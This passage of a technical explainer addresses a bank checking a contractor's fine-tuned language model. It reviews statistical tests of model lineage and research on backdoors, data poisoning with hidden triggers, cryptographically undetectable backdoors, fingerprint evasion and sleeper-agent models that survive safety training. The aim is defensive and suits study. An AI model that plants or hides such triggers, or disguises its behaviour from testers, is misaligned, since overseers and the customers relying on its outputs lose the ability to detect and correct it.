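The manifest should list the base model's hash next to the adapter's, since an adapter can behave differently on another base. The bank should then sign the copy it made, together with its wrapper code and server settings, and have its servers refuse anything without that signature.

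The claim about other examples matters most for the shell company's loans, but a dishonest contractor would word it the same way as an honest one. If the bank ever discovered the backdoor, a signed false statement would at least help it in court. The bank could train the adapter itself instead of relying on the claim, but it would still have to read the 20,000 examples, because whoever wrote them could have hidden the same instruction there.

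## Statistical tests of where a model came from

If the contractor hands over the adapter, the bank can build the assistant itself and will know which weights went into it. But if the contractor delivers only a merged and quantised file, the bank must trust or test any claim in the description about the base model. A lineage test compares a suspect model with a candidate ancestor and measures whether they are more alike than separately trained models would be. Some tests need the weights, but others need only the model's answers, so a Cursor customer could have tried one on Composer 2 without having the file.

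### Ancestry and other kinds of resemblance

In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) sort information about a model's supply chain into six categories. They work for Cisco and VAIL, which both make fingerprinting software, which measures traits a model tends to share with its relatives but not with other models.

| Category | What it covers | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
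| Organisational attribution | Who developed, released or distributed the model | The base model's developer and the contractor |
| Model-weight provenance | The base models, fine-tunes, merges and other steps behind the weights | Whether the file descends from the named base model |
| Data provenance | Where the training and test data came from | The 20,000 sample questions, and the web pages behind the base model |
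| Model-mediated training influence | Other models that wrote examples or graded answers | Any chatbot that the contractor used to write sample answers |
| Operational control | Who hosts the system and can update it | The bank |
| Behavioural characteristics | How the model acts in tests | How it summarises a customer's file |

Lineage tests are meant to detect whether one model's weights came from another's, but two models can also be alike because of shared data or the influence of other models. Models trained on the same web pages finish many sentences the same way. If the contractor used Qwen to write the sample answers, the assistant may sound like Qwen without containing any of its weights. The publisher's name doesn't reliably show where the weights came from either, as the Composer 2 case demonstrated.

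Chang and colleagues' definition of weight provenance includes formal distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, but excludes training on text that another model wrote. The new model may contain none of the old model's weights in either case, so a buyer should check which definition a supplier or tool uses.

### Comparing the next word

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, rely on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes only some of a model's habits. They give the suspect g and the candidate ancestor f the same unfinished sentences, such as "Scholars carefully examined the fragile", and record the next token (a word or part of a word) that each model considers most likely. They avoid sentences with an obvious ending, which almost any two models would finish alike. Over T prompts, the rate of agreement is:

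μ = (1/T) Σ (from j = 1 to T) 1[f(xⱼ) = g(xⱼ)]

The bracketed term is 1 when the two tokens match and 0 otherwise. No fixed rate of agreement proves descent, because unrelated models also agree quite often. The researchers therefore measure how often the suspect agrees with control models, which are similar in purpose to the candidate but are not ancestors of the suspect. The candidate must agree with the suspect more often than every control does, by a larger margin than chance would explain.

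In an invented example, the bank's file agrees with the named base model on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 540. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives:

z = (0.62 − 0.54) / √(2 × 0.58 × 0.42 / 1,000) ≈ 3.6

Here 0.58 is the average of the two rates. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in the base model's favour would occur about once in 7,000 trials. The formula treats the two counts as independent although they come from the same prompts. If both models tend to match the suspect on the same easy prompts, this makes the test slightly too cautious.

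The bank would make this comparison with every control model, and each comparison adds another chance of a false positive. Nikolić and colleagues correct for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method. With ten control models, the bank sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, up to the largest with 0.05. It accepts the claimed ancestry only if all ten pass. All ten pass in the example because even the closest control model gives a p-value of about 0.00015.

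The researchers tried the test on two sets of models from Hugging Face. One had ten pre-trained models with one to four billion weights and 100 fine-tunes of them. The other had 57 smaller pre-trained models and 383 derived from them. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90–95% of the parents the test named were correct (precision), and it found 80–90% of the true parents (recall). The answer key for the larger set was imperfect because the researchers had to infer the base model from names, descriptions or similar weights when uploaders hadn't declared one.

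Precision depends heavily on the choice of control models. When the researchers used only four, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% on the first set and below 10% on the second, which included specialised models for medicine and code. Two medical models may agree often because they share a subject, and comparing them with general-purpose models makes that agreement look like evidence that one was derived from the other.

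More prompts don't always help, because they also make the test more sensitive to differences in similarity that descent didn't cause. On the larger set, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. Suppose an unrelated model agrees with the suspect 60% of the time, and the best control model agrees with it 58% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, z is 0.9, and the test correctly finds no parent. With 100,000 prompts, z is 9.1, and the test wrongly identifies the unrelated model as the parent.

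The bank only has to check the parent the contractor named, which is easier than finding an unknown one. When Nikolić and colleagues tested named parents, precision was close to 100%, but they chose the wrong parents at random from the other pre-trained models. A contractor who lied would probably name a close relative of the real base model, because the tokenizer and table sizes would often show that a model from another family wasn't the parent.

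The method is weakest on close relatives. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried it on two models from Pythia, a family of open research models. The developers had trained one on a large collection of text and the other, separately, on the same collection with duplicates removed. The two models agreed on 79.8% of tokens, while one of them agreed with its own fine-tune on only 77.1%. With the control models from the smaller benchmark, the test would have classified the two as related, with a p-value of about 0.00001.

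Adding another model trained on the same text to the controls would probably have prevented this error. But for most commercial models, only the developer has the training data, so the bank could not get such a control unless the developer had released one.

### Traces of the training order

Kuditipudi and colleagues propose a test that avoids the problem of shared data. A language model memorizes text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so a second developer who used the same data would almost certainly have a different order. If the suspect predicts the candidate's later training examples better than its earlier ones, it probably inherited that pattern from the candidate.

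To run the test, somebody takes a random sample of the candidate's training examples. For each example xᵢ, they record its position tᵢ in the training order, the probability q(xᵢ) that the suspect gives it, and the probability r(xᵢ) that an unrelated reference model gives it. They then calculate a rank correlation:

ρ = correlation between the ranks of log[q(xᵢ)/r(xᵢ)] and the ranks of tᵢ

Dividing by r(xᵢ) adjusts for passages that are easy for any model to predict. The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample can still make it convincing. For small correlations, the test statistic is roughly ρ√n, where n is the number of examples. If ρ is 0.01, the statistic is 1 with 10,000 examples, which is unremarkable. With a million examples it is 10, which would almost never happen by chance.

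The p-value is valid because the order of the training data was random. If the suspect has no connection with the candidate's training run, the real order is no more likely than any other shuffle of the same data to give a high correlation. When the tester compares it with 999 random reshufflings, it therefore has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first. This holds whatever the data contain and however similar the two models are for other reasons. The Pythia twins, which would have produced a false match in the token comparison, give no significant result here.

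The researchers tested 41 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, another open family. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for 25 of the 29 Pythia fine-tunes and below 10⁻⁴ for all 12 OLMo fine-tunes. The test failed most clearly on three small models that further training had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. It also revealed a mistake in the developers' documentation, which stated that one widely used Pythia model was trained on the text without duplicates. The model showed no trace of that text's order but matched the order of the full text with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so somebody had evidently mislabelled it.

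The paper is inconsistent about how much text this took. Its main part gives 100,000 tokens for Pythia and five million for OLMo, but the appendix gives 100,000 sequences for Pythia and one to five million for OLMo. At 64 tokens per sequence, the appendix figures come to about 6.4 million tokens for Pythia and 64 to 320 million for OLMo. The appendix is more likely to be right, because the cost estimate also assumes that a tester typically needs 64 million tokens to get a p-value below 0.001. A sample of that size would have cost about $180 through the API of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini in May 2025. The bank could run the test on its own machines, since a million sequences took about 75 minutes for a model of 6.9 billion weights on a single graphics processor.

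If an API returns words but not probabilities, the tester can estimate the probabilities from the answers. Doing this with three million prompts and one answer to each gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model.

The test result depends heavily on the reference model. In one comparison using 20 million tokens, the p-value was about 10⁻¹⁹ with a Pythia twin as the reference, 0.008 with a Llama model, and 0.2 with no reference. Few commercial models have a published twin that could serve as the reference.

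The bank's main obstacle is that it doesn't know the order of the base model's training data. Most developers keep this secret, partly because of copyright disputes. The researchers suggest that developers could reveal the order of a harmless subset, such as Wikipedia articles. A developer could also run the test on a model that a customer sends in. Even then, a tiny p-value would show only that the suspect model depends in some way on the candidate's training run. A model trained on the candidate's outputs might also depend on it, but the researchers did not test that case.

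### Models with several ancestors

The contractor's file may well have more than one ancestor. Developers often release a pre-trained model and then a version trained to hold conversations, and a contractor would probably start from the latter. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, therefore look for a set of ancestors instead of a single parent. Their procedure has four steps:

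1. Measure how far each candidate's answers differ from the suspect's over many prompts.
2. Test whether all the candidates could be equally distant from the suspect. For each prompt, the program shuffles the distances among the candidates. It repeats this 1,000 times to learn how far ahead of the average the closest candidate would be by luck.
3. If the closest candidate is too close for luck to explain, move it into the set of likely ancestors.
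4. Repeat with the remaining candidates until none stands out.

Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the chance that the set their method returns includes every true ancestor is at least 1 − α, where α is a risk the user chooses. With α at 5%, they tried the method on suspect models with two true ancestors among 50 candidates. The set contained both ancestors in 96% of cases and had 2.1 members on average. The 455 models in the benchmark had at most three billion weights. Most of the experiments used 100,000 prompts, though performance levelled off between 15,000 and 70,000.

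This guarantee limits the risk of missing an ancestor but not of listing an unrelated model. Some unrelated models are closer to the suspect model than others, so with enough prompts the procedure could in principle list the closer ones as ancestors. In the Pythia experiment, agreement ranged from 49% to 65% among unrelated models from other developers. Unrelated models were rarely listed in the experiments, and even with α at 30% and 100 candidates, the average set had fewer than four members. A second proof shows that the method will find exactly the right set, but it assumes that every true ancestor is closer to the suspect model than every unrelated model is.

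A guarantee against misses is useful if researchers announce a flaw in a base model and the bank wants to find every system derived from it. The bank can check a few wrongly flagged models by hand, but it would keep using any affected model that the test missed.

### Shared wrong answers

*STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model descends from a candidate ancestor by checking whether they make the same mistakes, since unrelated models often agree on right answers. It gives the candidate 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions, with the options in four orders. It keeps the questions on which the candidate favours the same wrong option in most orders and an unrelated model seldom chooses it. From these, it picks the 40 on which the candidate's preference is strongest and the unrelated model is least likely to choose the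 same option. The suspect answers each question in all four orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the candidate's.

In one example, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions chose the same option as its parent on 39 of 40 selected questions. A separately trained Qwen model matched the parent on 10, the number expected from random guessing among four options.

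The main trial used 56 public models in seven groups. Each group consisted of a pre-trained model and versions derived from it, such as merges of several models' weights, adapters, quantised copies and distilled models. The researchers compared 98 related pairs with 672 unrelated ones. Three of the groups started from different Qwen models, and pairs that spanned two of these groups counted as unrelated. With the threshold set so that at most 1% of unrelated pairs passed, Stemma recognised 87.8% of the related pairs. It scored a random related pair higher than a random unrelated pair 96.7% of the time, a measure known as AUC. The test by Nikolić and colleagues had an AUC of 55.6%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

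The gap was mostly due to formatting. In the main trial, pre-trained models received plain text, while chat models received the same text inside their chat templates, which changed the next token. When every model received plain text, the older test reached 98.8% and Stemma 96.5%. Stemma still did better at the strict 1% threshold, recognising 89.8% of related pairs, compared with 81.6% for the best rival. The bank can send plain text to its own model file, so it could use either test. A customer with access only through a chat service would do better with Stemma, which also worked well when the researchers added hidden instructions or retrieved documents.

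In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) search for prompts that make a model consistently prefer one particular token over another, then check whether the suspect model has the same preferences. Their method has statistical guarantees, but it scored only 51.6% in the main Stemma trial. Researchers may not get the best results from methods they are comparing with their own, so someone else needs to repeat the trial.

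A high Stemma score wouldn't show the bank which of two models came first, because Zhang, Safronov and Martin counted any two models in the same group as related, even siblings. The "distilled" models in their trial were existing models that somebody had trained further on a stronger model's answers. Stemma identified the group that the weights came from, but the trial didn't measure whether it could identify the stronger model.

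### NVIDIA's Nemotron and Alibaba's Qwen

NVIDIA built some models in its Nemotron family by further training Qwen models, some from Meta's Llama, and some from its own base models. Its documentation states which are which, so Chang and colleagues could use it to check their tests of whether a model still resembles its ancestors after another company has trained and renamed it.

They used two methods. Cisco's program combines five measurements taken from the weights. VAIL's program passes fixed text through a model and summarises how the outputs depend on the inputs. For each Nemotron model, the researchers listed its closest neighbours, which were 15 of the 184 models in Cisco's catalogue and 100 of the 1,159 in VAIL's. They then calculated what they call enrichment:

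enrichment = Qwen's share of the neighbours / Qwen's share of the catalogue

A value of 1 means that Qwen models are no more common among the neighbours than in the catalogue as a whole.

| Origin of the Nemotron model's weights | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Enrichment | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 1.74 | 28.1% | 1.89 |
| NVIDIA | 11.9% | 0.99 | 20.4% | 1.37 |
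| Llama | 0.0% | 0.00 | 3.9% | 0.26 |

Both methods put the three groups in the order the documentation predicts. For the models built from Qwen, the 95% confidence intervals were 1.46 to 2.02 with Cisco's method and 1.53 to 2.24 with VAIL's. Google's models had no more Qwen neighbours than expected by chance, and Meta's had far fewer, so the pattern isn't just because Qwen is common. As the researchers acknowledge, the intervals are probably too narrow because several of the Nemotron models are variants of one another.

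These group averages reveal little about any single model. In Cisco's catalogue, a Nemotron model built from Qwen had about three Qwen models among its 15 neighbours, compared with 1.8 expected by chance. In VAIL's catalogue, at least one such model had no Qwen models among its 100 neighbours. The counting method may partly explain this, because two Nemotron models built from the same Qwen model are likely to be neighbours, but the researchers counted both as NVIDIA's. The bank needs a false positive rate for deciding whether one particular model descends from another, and the study doesn't give one.

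A model can be influenced by another model without being descended from it, and the models that NVIDIA built from its own weights may be an example. Cisco's measurements of weights put them no closer to Qwen than chance, but VAIL's measurements of behaviour put them somewhat closer. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which may have made its own models behave more like Qwen. The researchers could not rule out other explanations, such as differences between the two catalogues.

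Cisco and VAIL both benefit if buyers believe fingerprinting works, but Chang and colleagues draw restrained conclusions. They warn that similarity, even between weights, does not prove descent. They would use similarity to spot inconsistencies in a supplier's records and decide which models to investigate. To accept a claim of ancestry, they would require official documentation, a check of the actual model files or an authoritative outside analysis.

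### Suppliers who disguise a model

Nikolić and colleagues and the Stemma researchers assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to mislead the test. That assumption is reasonable when a bank is sorting out its old records, but not when it is checking a contractor who may be lying. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) showed that a determined host could evade ten other published fingerprinting schemes.

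Keeping the test prompts secret helps against attackers who try to disguise a model's origin. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) proposes a test that compares the internal calculations of two models, and describes an attack by somebody who knows exactly how the test works. The attacker trains the model to do its normal job while making its calculations differ from its ancestor's on a set of prompts. The disguise quickly succeeded on those prompts. The model's owner then ran the test with 200 private prompts. For one model, Falcon3-7B, doubling the emphasis on disguise reduced the similarity on the private prompts only slightly further and made the model much worse at its job.

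Stemma draws its questions from a public collection, so an attacker could train a model to change its answers to the whole collection. Its designers suggest using private questions or mixing several sources.

Most of these researchers consider a developer who suspects that somebody has secretly copied its model. The bank's problem is partly the reverse, because the contractor wants the file to look like a descendant of the model it named and so might forge a resemblance. *SELF* (2025) covers both kinds of deception. It identifies a model by a fingerprint, a set of numbers calculated from its weight tables. Attempts to hide a model's identity, or to imitate an unrelated model, changed the fingerprint only a little and made the model much less useful.

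Because the bank has the file, it can also use a simpler test, which is to convert the four-bit weights back to approximate numbers and compare each table with the same table in the named base model. If the contractor trained a small adapter on that base, the correlation between the two tables should be close to 1, even after quantisation. If the two models started from different random weights, it should be within about 0.0005 of zero for a table of 16.8 million numbers.

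Someone could defeat this simple comparison by reordering a model's internal units, which scrambles the tables but doesn't change the model's answers. *SELF* uses singular values, among other numbers. They measure how strongly a table stretches its inputs in different directions, and they stay the same when its rows and columns are reordered. A supplier trying to fake descent has no reason to scramble the tables, so a correlation near 1 would be strong evidence for the contractor's claim.

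Fingerprints based on behaviour can also be damaged by accident. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a model by its internal pattern when it refuses a request. The pattern survived quantisation, fine-tuning, adapters and merging, but was vulnerable to changes that break a model's safety training. Careless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so even an honest contractor might damage this fingerprint.

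### Choosing a test

| Test | Access needed | Error guarantee | Merging and distillation | Deliberate disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token agreement (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers from the suspect, candidate and controls | Limits chance errors in comparing similarity, not errors about descent | Did well with plain text in a trial that included both | Outside the study |
| Training order (Kuditipudi and colleagues) | The candidate's training order; probabilities or many answers from the suspect | Exact p-value if the developer shuffled the data | Included some averaged models; distillation untested | Untested |
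| Provenance set (Qiu and colleagues) | Answers to tens of thousands of prompts | Limits missed ancestors, given enough prompts | Tested on chains of descent, not separately on merges or distillation | Untested |
| Stemma | The candidate's probabilities; answers from the suspect | None, but measured at a 1% false positive rate | Included both, but did not try to identify teacher models | Outside the study |
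| Cisco's program (Chang and colleagues) | Weights | None in the Nemotron study | Not measured separately | Untested |
| VAIL's program (Chang and colleagues) | Numerical outputs for fixed text | None in the Nemotron study | Not measured separately | Untested |

To check the contractor's file, the bank should start with the weights, because it has them and comparing them takes little compute. If the tables closely match those of the named base model, the bank doesn't need elaborate statistics. If they don't, it should ask the contractor to explain the difference and supply the adapter. It could also run a behavioural test, using the models most closely related to the base model as controls. The bank should write its own prompts for this test and keep them private.

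A model's origin is harder to identify when the model is behind an API. Suppose the bank buys 20 services built on language models, and three of them secretly use a base model with a newly discovered flaw. At the error rates measured for Stemma, and treating the results as independent, the bank would have about a 32% chance of missing at least one of the three and a 16% chance of wrongly flagging at least one of the other 17. So it should use the results to decide which suppliers to question first, but still ask all 20 which base model they use.

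Even if the bank correctly identified the assistant's ancestry, it would not know whether the assistant was safe. Descent from a flawed model is a reason to look for the flaw, since a backdoor can survive further training, but the fine-tune may not have inherited it. Chang and colleagues say that finding out requires separate tests of security and behaviour. Descent from a well-tested model does not prove the assistant safe either. Lineage tests are designed to recognise a model after fine-tuning, so a fine-tune that hides the shell company's loans would pass as easily as one that reports them.

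## How hidden behaviour gets into a fine-tune and whether it can be removed

A lineage test cannot show whether the assistant hides the shell company's loans, so the bank has to look for the fault directly. The obvious method is to ask the assistant many questions and read the answers, which works well for finding ordinary faults but badly for finding deliberate ones.

### What a clean test run rules out

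Suppose the assistant gives bad answers to a fraction p of the questions it will meet in use. If reviewers draw n questions at random from the same source, the chance that every answer is good is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean run is:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This rule gives the earlier bound of one bad answer in a thousand after 3,000 clean ones. An assistant that misread the dates in 1% of files would have less than one chance in a trillion of passing all 3,000 tests.

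A trigger can be much rarer than that. Suppose three of the bank's 60,000 customer files mention the shell company. If the reviewers pick 3,000 files at random, they have a 14% chance of including at least one of the three, and they would still have to notice that the summary left something out. Testing all 60,000 files wouldn't rule out a trigger, because it could be a phrase that a borrower will put in a letter next year. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹⁶ four-word sequences, and testing them all at a million a second would take more than 300 years.

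*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. A bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service, telling them how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan. The bank's spot-checks on random applications miss this because almost no ordinary application contains the right digits.

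The trigger may also lie outside the question. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists triggers that depend on which tools the model can use, or on what has happened over several turns of a conversation. Tests in a plain chat window would not set these off, so the bank should test the assistant with its search and e-mail tools connected.

### Proofs that some backdoors are undetectable

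Reviewers could search deliberately for triggers or study the weights instead of testing at random. Goldwasser, Kim and their colleagues proved in 2022 that even these methods fail for some models, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

The first construction works on any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) and hides the backdoor from a tester who can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input, and the model misbehaves only when the signature is valid. To find such an input without the attacker's key, the tester would have to forge a signature. The proof doesn't cover a tester who reads the weights, where the added check might be visible.

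The second construction holds up even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. It applies to classifiers that first turn an input x into many random features of the form cos(2π(g·x + b)), where g is a list of random numbers, and then learn how much weight to give each feature. The attacker chooses a secret list of numbers k and picks each g so that g·k is very close to a whole number m plus a half. Adding k to the input then has this effect on every feature:

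cos(2π(g·x + b + m + ½)) = −cos(2π(g·x + b))

All the features change sign, so the classifier's answer flips. The attacker used the agreed data and training method and tampered only with the random numbers. Telling these numbers from properly generated ones is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. An auditor who repeats the training steps would therefore also have to control where the random numbers come from.

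Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this second backdoor with two ordinary Python libraries. They found no difference between clean and tampered models in statistical tests. Those results add little to the proof, which covers every efficient test, but the implementation shows that an attacker wouldn't need specialised cryptographic software.

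Some real backdoors may still be detectable. The second construction covers networks with a single layer of random features, while the bank's assistant has many layers of learned weights. It also requires the attacker to add small numbers to the input, which makes sense for an image but not for a letter. The protection from detection applies only to backdoors built in this way. The 2022 paper suggests that backdoors planted through poisoned training data would probably leave detectable traces.

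Researchers have since extended the proofs to more realistic models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deep networks whose first layer is random and never trained. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) covers ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. Its backdoor worked on more than 93% of triggered images in one standard collection and lowered normal accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

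| Construction | Models covered | What the tester may see | What the hiding depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Any classifier | Answers only | Nobody can forge signatures |
| Random features (2022) | Networks with one hidden layer | Everything | Lattice problems, or a similar problem about graphs, are hard |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random first layer | Everything | No assumption: even unlimited computing power gives little advantage |
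| Choudhary and colleagues | Pre-trained image classifiers | Everything | Finding a faint pattern in random noise is hard |

In the last of these, Choudhary and colleagues hide the backdoor under random noise added to the weights, and prove that a tester can't distinguish the result from noise alone. But a buyer who had the original classifier could subtract its weights and see that somebody had added noise, which an honest supplier would have to explain.

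A 2024 construction for hiding behaviour in language models scrambles programs so thoroughly that nobody can work out what they do. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this is far too slow for practical use, and that even the untampered models in the proof must contain scrambled programs.

### Why poisoned examples give less protection

The contractor would find it much easier to add bad examples to the training data than to build any of these. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a backdoor planted this way cannot have the same protection. The attacker gives the model examples labelled as triggers or ordinary inputs, and the model learns the rule that separates them. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and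 the backdoor doesn't work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. In one test, each input was a list of 16 numbers, and the trigger depended on whether the number in one secret position was large. The attackers' models recognised new triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85–93%. When the trigger depended on a secret calculation involving all 16 numbers, both sets of models did no better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples but had not learned the rule.

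The bank can't make much use of this, because it has no labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko tried producing some with software that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked fairly well when the trigger was a set of up to eight words that all had to appear, but usually failed with ten. The software was also given the bad answer to look for, so the bank would have to guess that the assistant was leaving out loans before it could search for the trigger. The proof also doesn't apply if the contractor edits the weights directly.

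### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender might be able to neutralise a backdoor even if it is impossible to find. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The simplest version works when the right answers follow a linear rule, so that f(x + u) = f(x) + f(u). To find the answer for x, the defender picks a random u, asks the model about x + u and u, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The attacker may have made the model wrong at x, but the defender asks only about two other inputs, which both look random. If the model is wrong on 5% of random inputs, the subtraction gives a wrong result at most 10% of the time. Repeating it 15 times with new values of u and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to about one in 30,000.

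The 2024 proofs cover linear rules, polynomials and some functions of yes-or-no inputs. Nobody knows how to do the equivalent for text summaries, which would mean adding a random letter to a customer's file, summarising the result and then subtracting the letter's effect from the summary. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models.

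### How little poisoned data is enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added documents to the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. This backdoor failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

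The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning when Souly and colleagues trained an eight-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the harmless data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The bank therefore can't count on its 20,000 examples to dilute a few bad ones. The researchers did not test subtler behaviour, such as leaving one company's loans out of an otherwise good summary, and the number of poisoned examples needed for that may be different.

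*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied the kind of adapter the bank's contractor used. The base model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, and the adapter was trained to recognise prompts that try to hijack an AI system. Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones, or about 4.4% of the total. Each poisoned example was a hijacking attempt that began with a citation of a particular internet standard (an RFC) and was labelled "benign".

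The adapter then let through every hijacking attempt that began with the citation. Without the citation, it was correct about 96% of the time, the same as a clean adapter, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the backdoor. With 15 poisoned examples the attack worked 31% of the time on average, and with 23 it worked 92% of the time. On a version of Qwen with seven billion weights, 15 examples were enough for the attack to work 96% of the time.

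Lelle also tried other opening phrases to see how closely an input had to resemble the original trigger. The figures below are the share of hijacking attempts that the adapter let through.

| Text placed before the attempt | 25 poisoned examples | 50 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| The citation used in training | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 92% | 96% |
| Similar citations of other standards, such as ISO or NIST | 20% | 17% |
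| Random rare phrases | 3% | 3% |

The adapter had mostly learned to react to "RFC" rather than to technical citations in general. A tester who tried any RFC would have found the backdoor, but one who tried only ISO standards could easily have missed it. The trigger a model learns is also hard to predict. When Lelle trained a small Llama model on the same poisoned data, it reacted to almost any text starting with "per", the first word of the citation.

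Lelle tested two ways of detecting the poisoned adapters. One tries a set of opening phrases and checks whether any changes the answers unusually often. It caught all 30 poisoned adapters when the set included some RFC citations, and 25 or 26, depending on the measure, when it included none. The other measures how unevenly the adapter changes different parts of the model, without requiring guesses about the trigger. It separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on the smaller Qwen model but only slightly better than chance on the larger one.

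Neither method wrongly flagged a clean adapter, but Lelle had only four clean adapters to calibrate them on. A method that wrongly flags 53% of clean adapters would still have a 5% chance of passing all four. The phrase test also relied on knowing which answer was wrong, which is easy in a yes-or-no task but harder for the bank's assistant because it writes free text.

If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, 25 might be enough even among the bank's 20,000. An employee who read a random 200 would have a 22% chance of seeing at least one of the 25. If there were 250 poisoned examples, the chance would be 92%. Reading a sample is worthwhile, but only reading everything would reliably find 25, and even that would work only if the poisoned examples looked wrong.

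Some triggers don't appear in the text. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) shows that speech-recognition models can be made to misbehave when one particular person speaks, whatever that person says. Two minutes of real recordings, supplemented with synthetic speech, were enough. The backdoor worked on about 90% of the target's clips in one model and 97% in another, and other speakers rarely or never triggered it. If the bank later let staff dictate their questions, a test using only other people's voices would miss such a backdoor.

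A bank should be cautious about applying published success rates to its own model, because attacks that succeed in one paper may fail elsewhere. Li and colleagues repeated several published attacks under the same conditions for their survey of fine-tuning security, and found that some attacks that edit weights directly had less effect on newer models. Another attack, which carries a backdoor from one language to another, had worked almost perfectly on larger models in earlier research but failed completely on models with one to four billion weights.

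### Backdoors that later training activates

An attacker can also make a model that behaves well until the customer trains it further. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes a method in which the attacker, while preparing the model, repeatedly simulates the fine-tuning a customer might do and adjusts the weights so that bad behaviour appears after that fine-tuning but not before. The customer's own data can be harmless. The paper demonstrates the method with three behaviours: inserting advertisements, giving in to harmful requests and refusing reasonable ones.

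This is a serious problem for an organisation that tests a model only when it arrives. The bank could test the base model thoroughly, find nothing and still end up with a harmful assistant after an honest contractor fine-tunes the model. Comparing the assistant with its base model would reveal the change but wrongly implicate the contractor. The bank should repeat its tests after every round of training, including its own, and treat test results for a base model as evidence about that model alone.

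### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Further training can also weaken a backdoor. But the best-known early study, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), found that some backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, according to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them. This sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which could make the bad behaviour harder for testers to find.

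Later results are more mixed. Souly and colleagues found that additional clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Clean fine-tuning removed the voice backdoor that Krčo and colleagues had planted. Neither result shows that clean training would work on a backdoor designed to resist it. Huang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of backdoors built to survive several rounds of fine-tuning.

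Huang and colleagues tested a removal method for defenders who don't know the trigger. The defender trains a second backdoor into the model, with a known trigger, and then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. They tested it on agents built on Qwen3-8B, with hidden actions such as deleting files and transferring money.

Adding the second backdoor alone erased the original in about 56% of 115 experiments. In the rest, the original survived fully or partly, or its trigger set off the second backdoor's action. (The paper's counts for these other outcomes add up to 44, or 38% of 115, so the 56% may be too low.) After the defender also trained the model to ignore the second trigger, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

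An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four, adding another erased only 36% of the existing ones, although the complete procedure still got 19 of 21 below the 5% mark. Knowing one of the original triggers didn't guarantee success either, because training the model to ignore it disabled 52 of the 60 other backdoors measured but did not disable the other eight.

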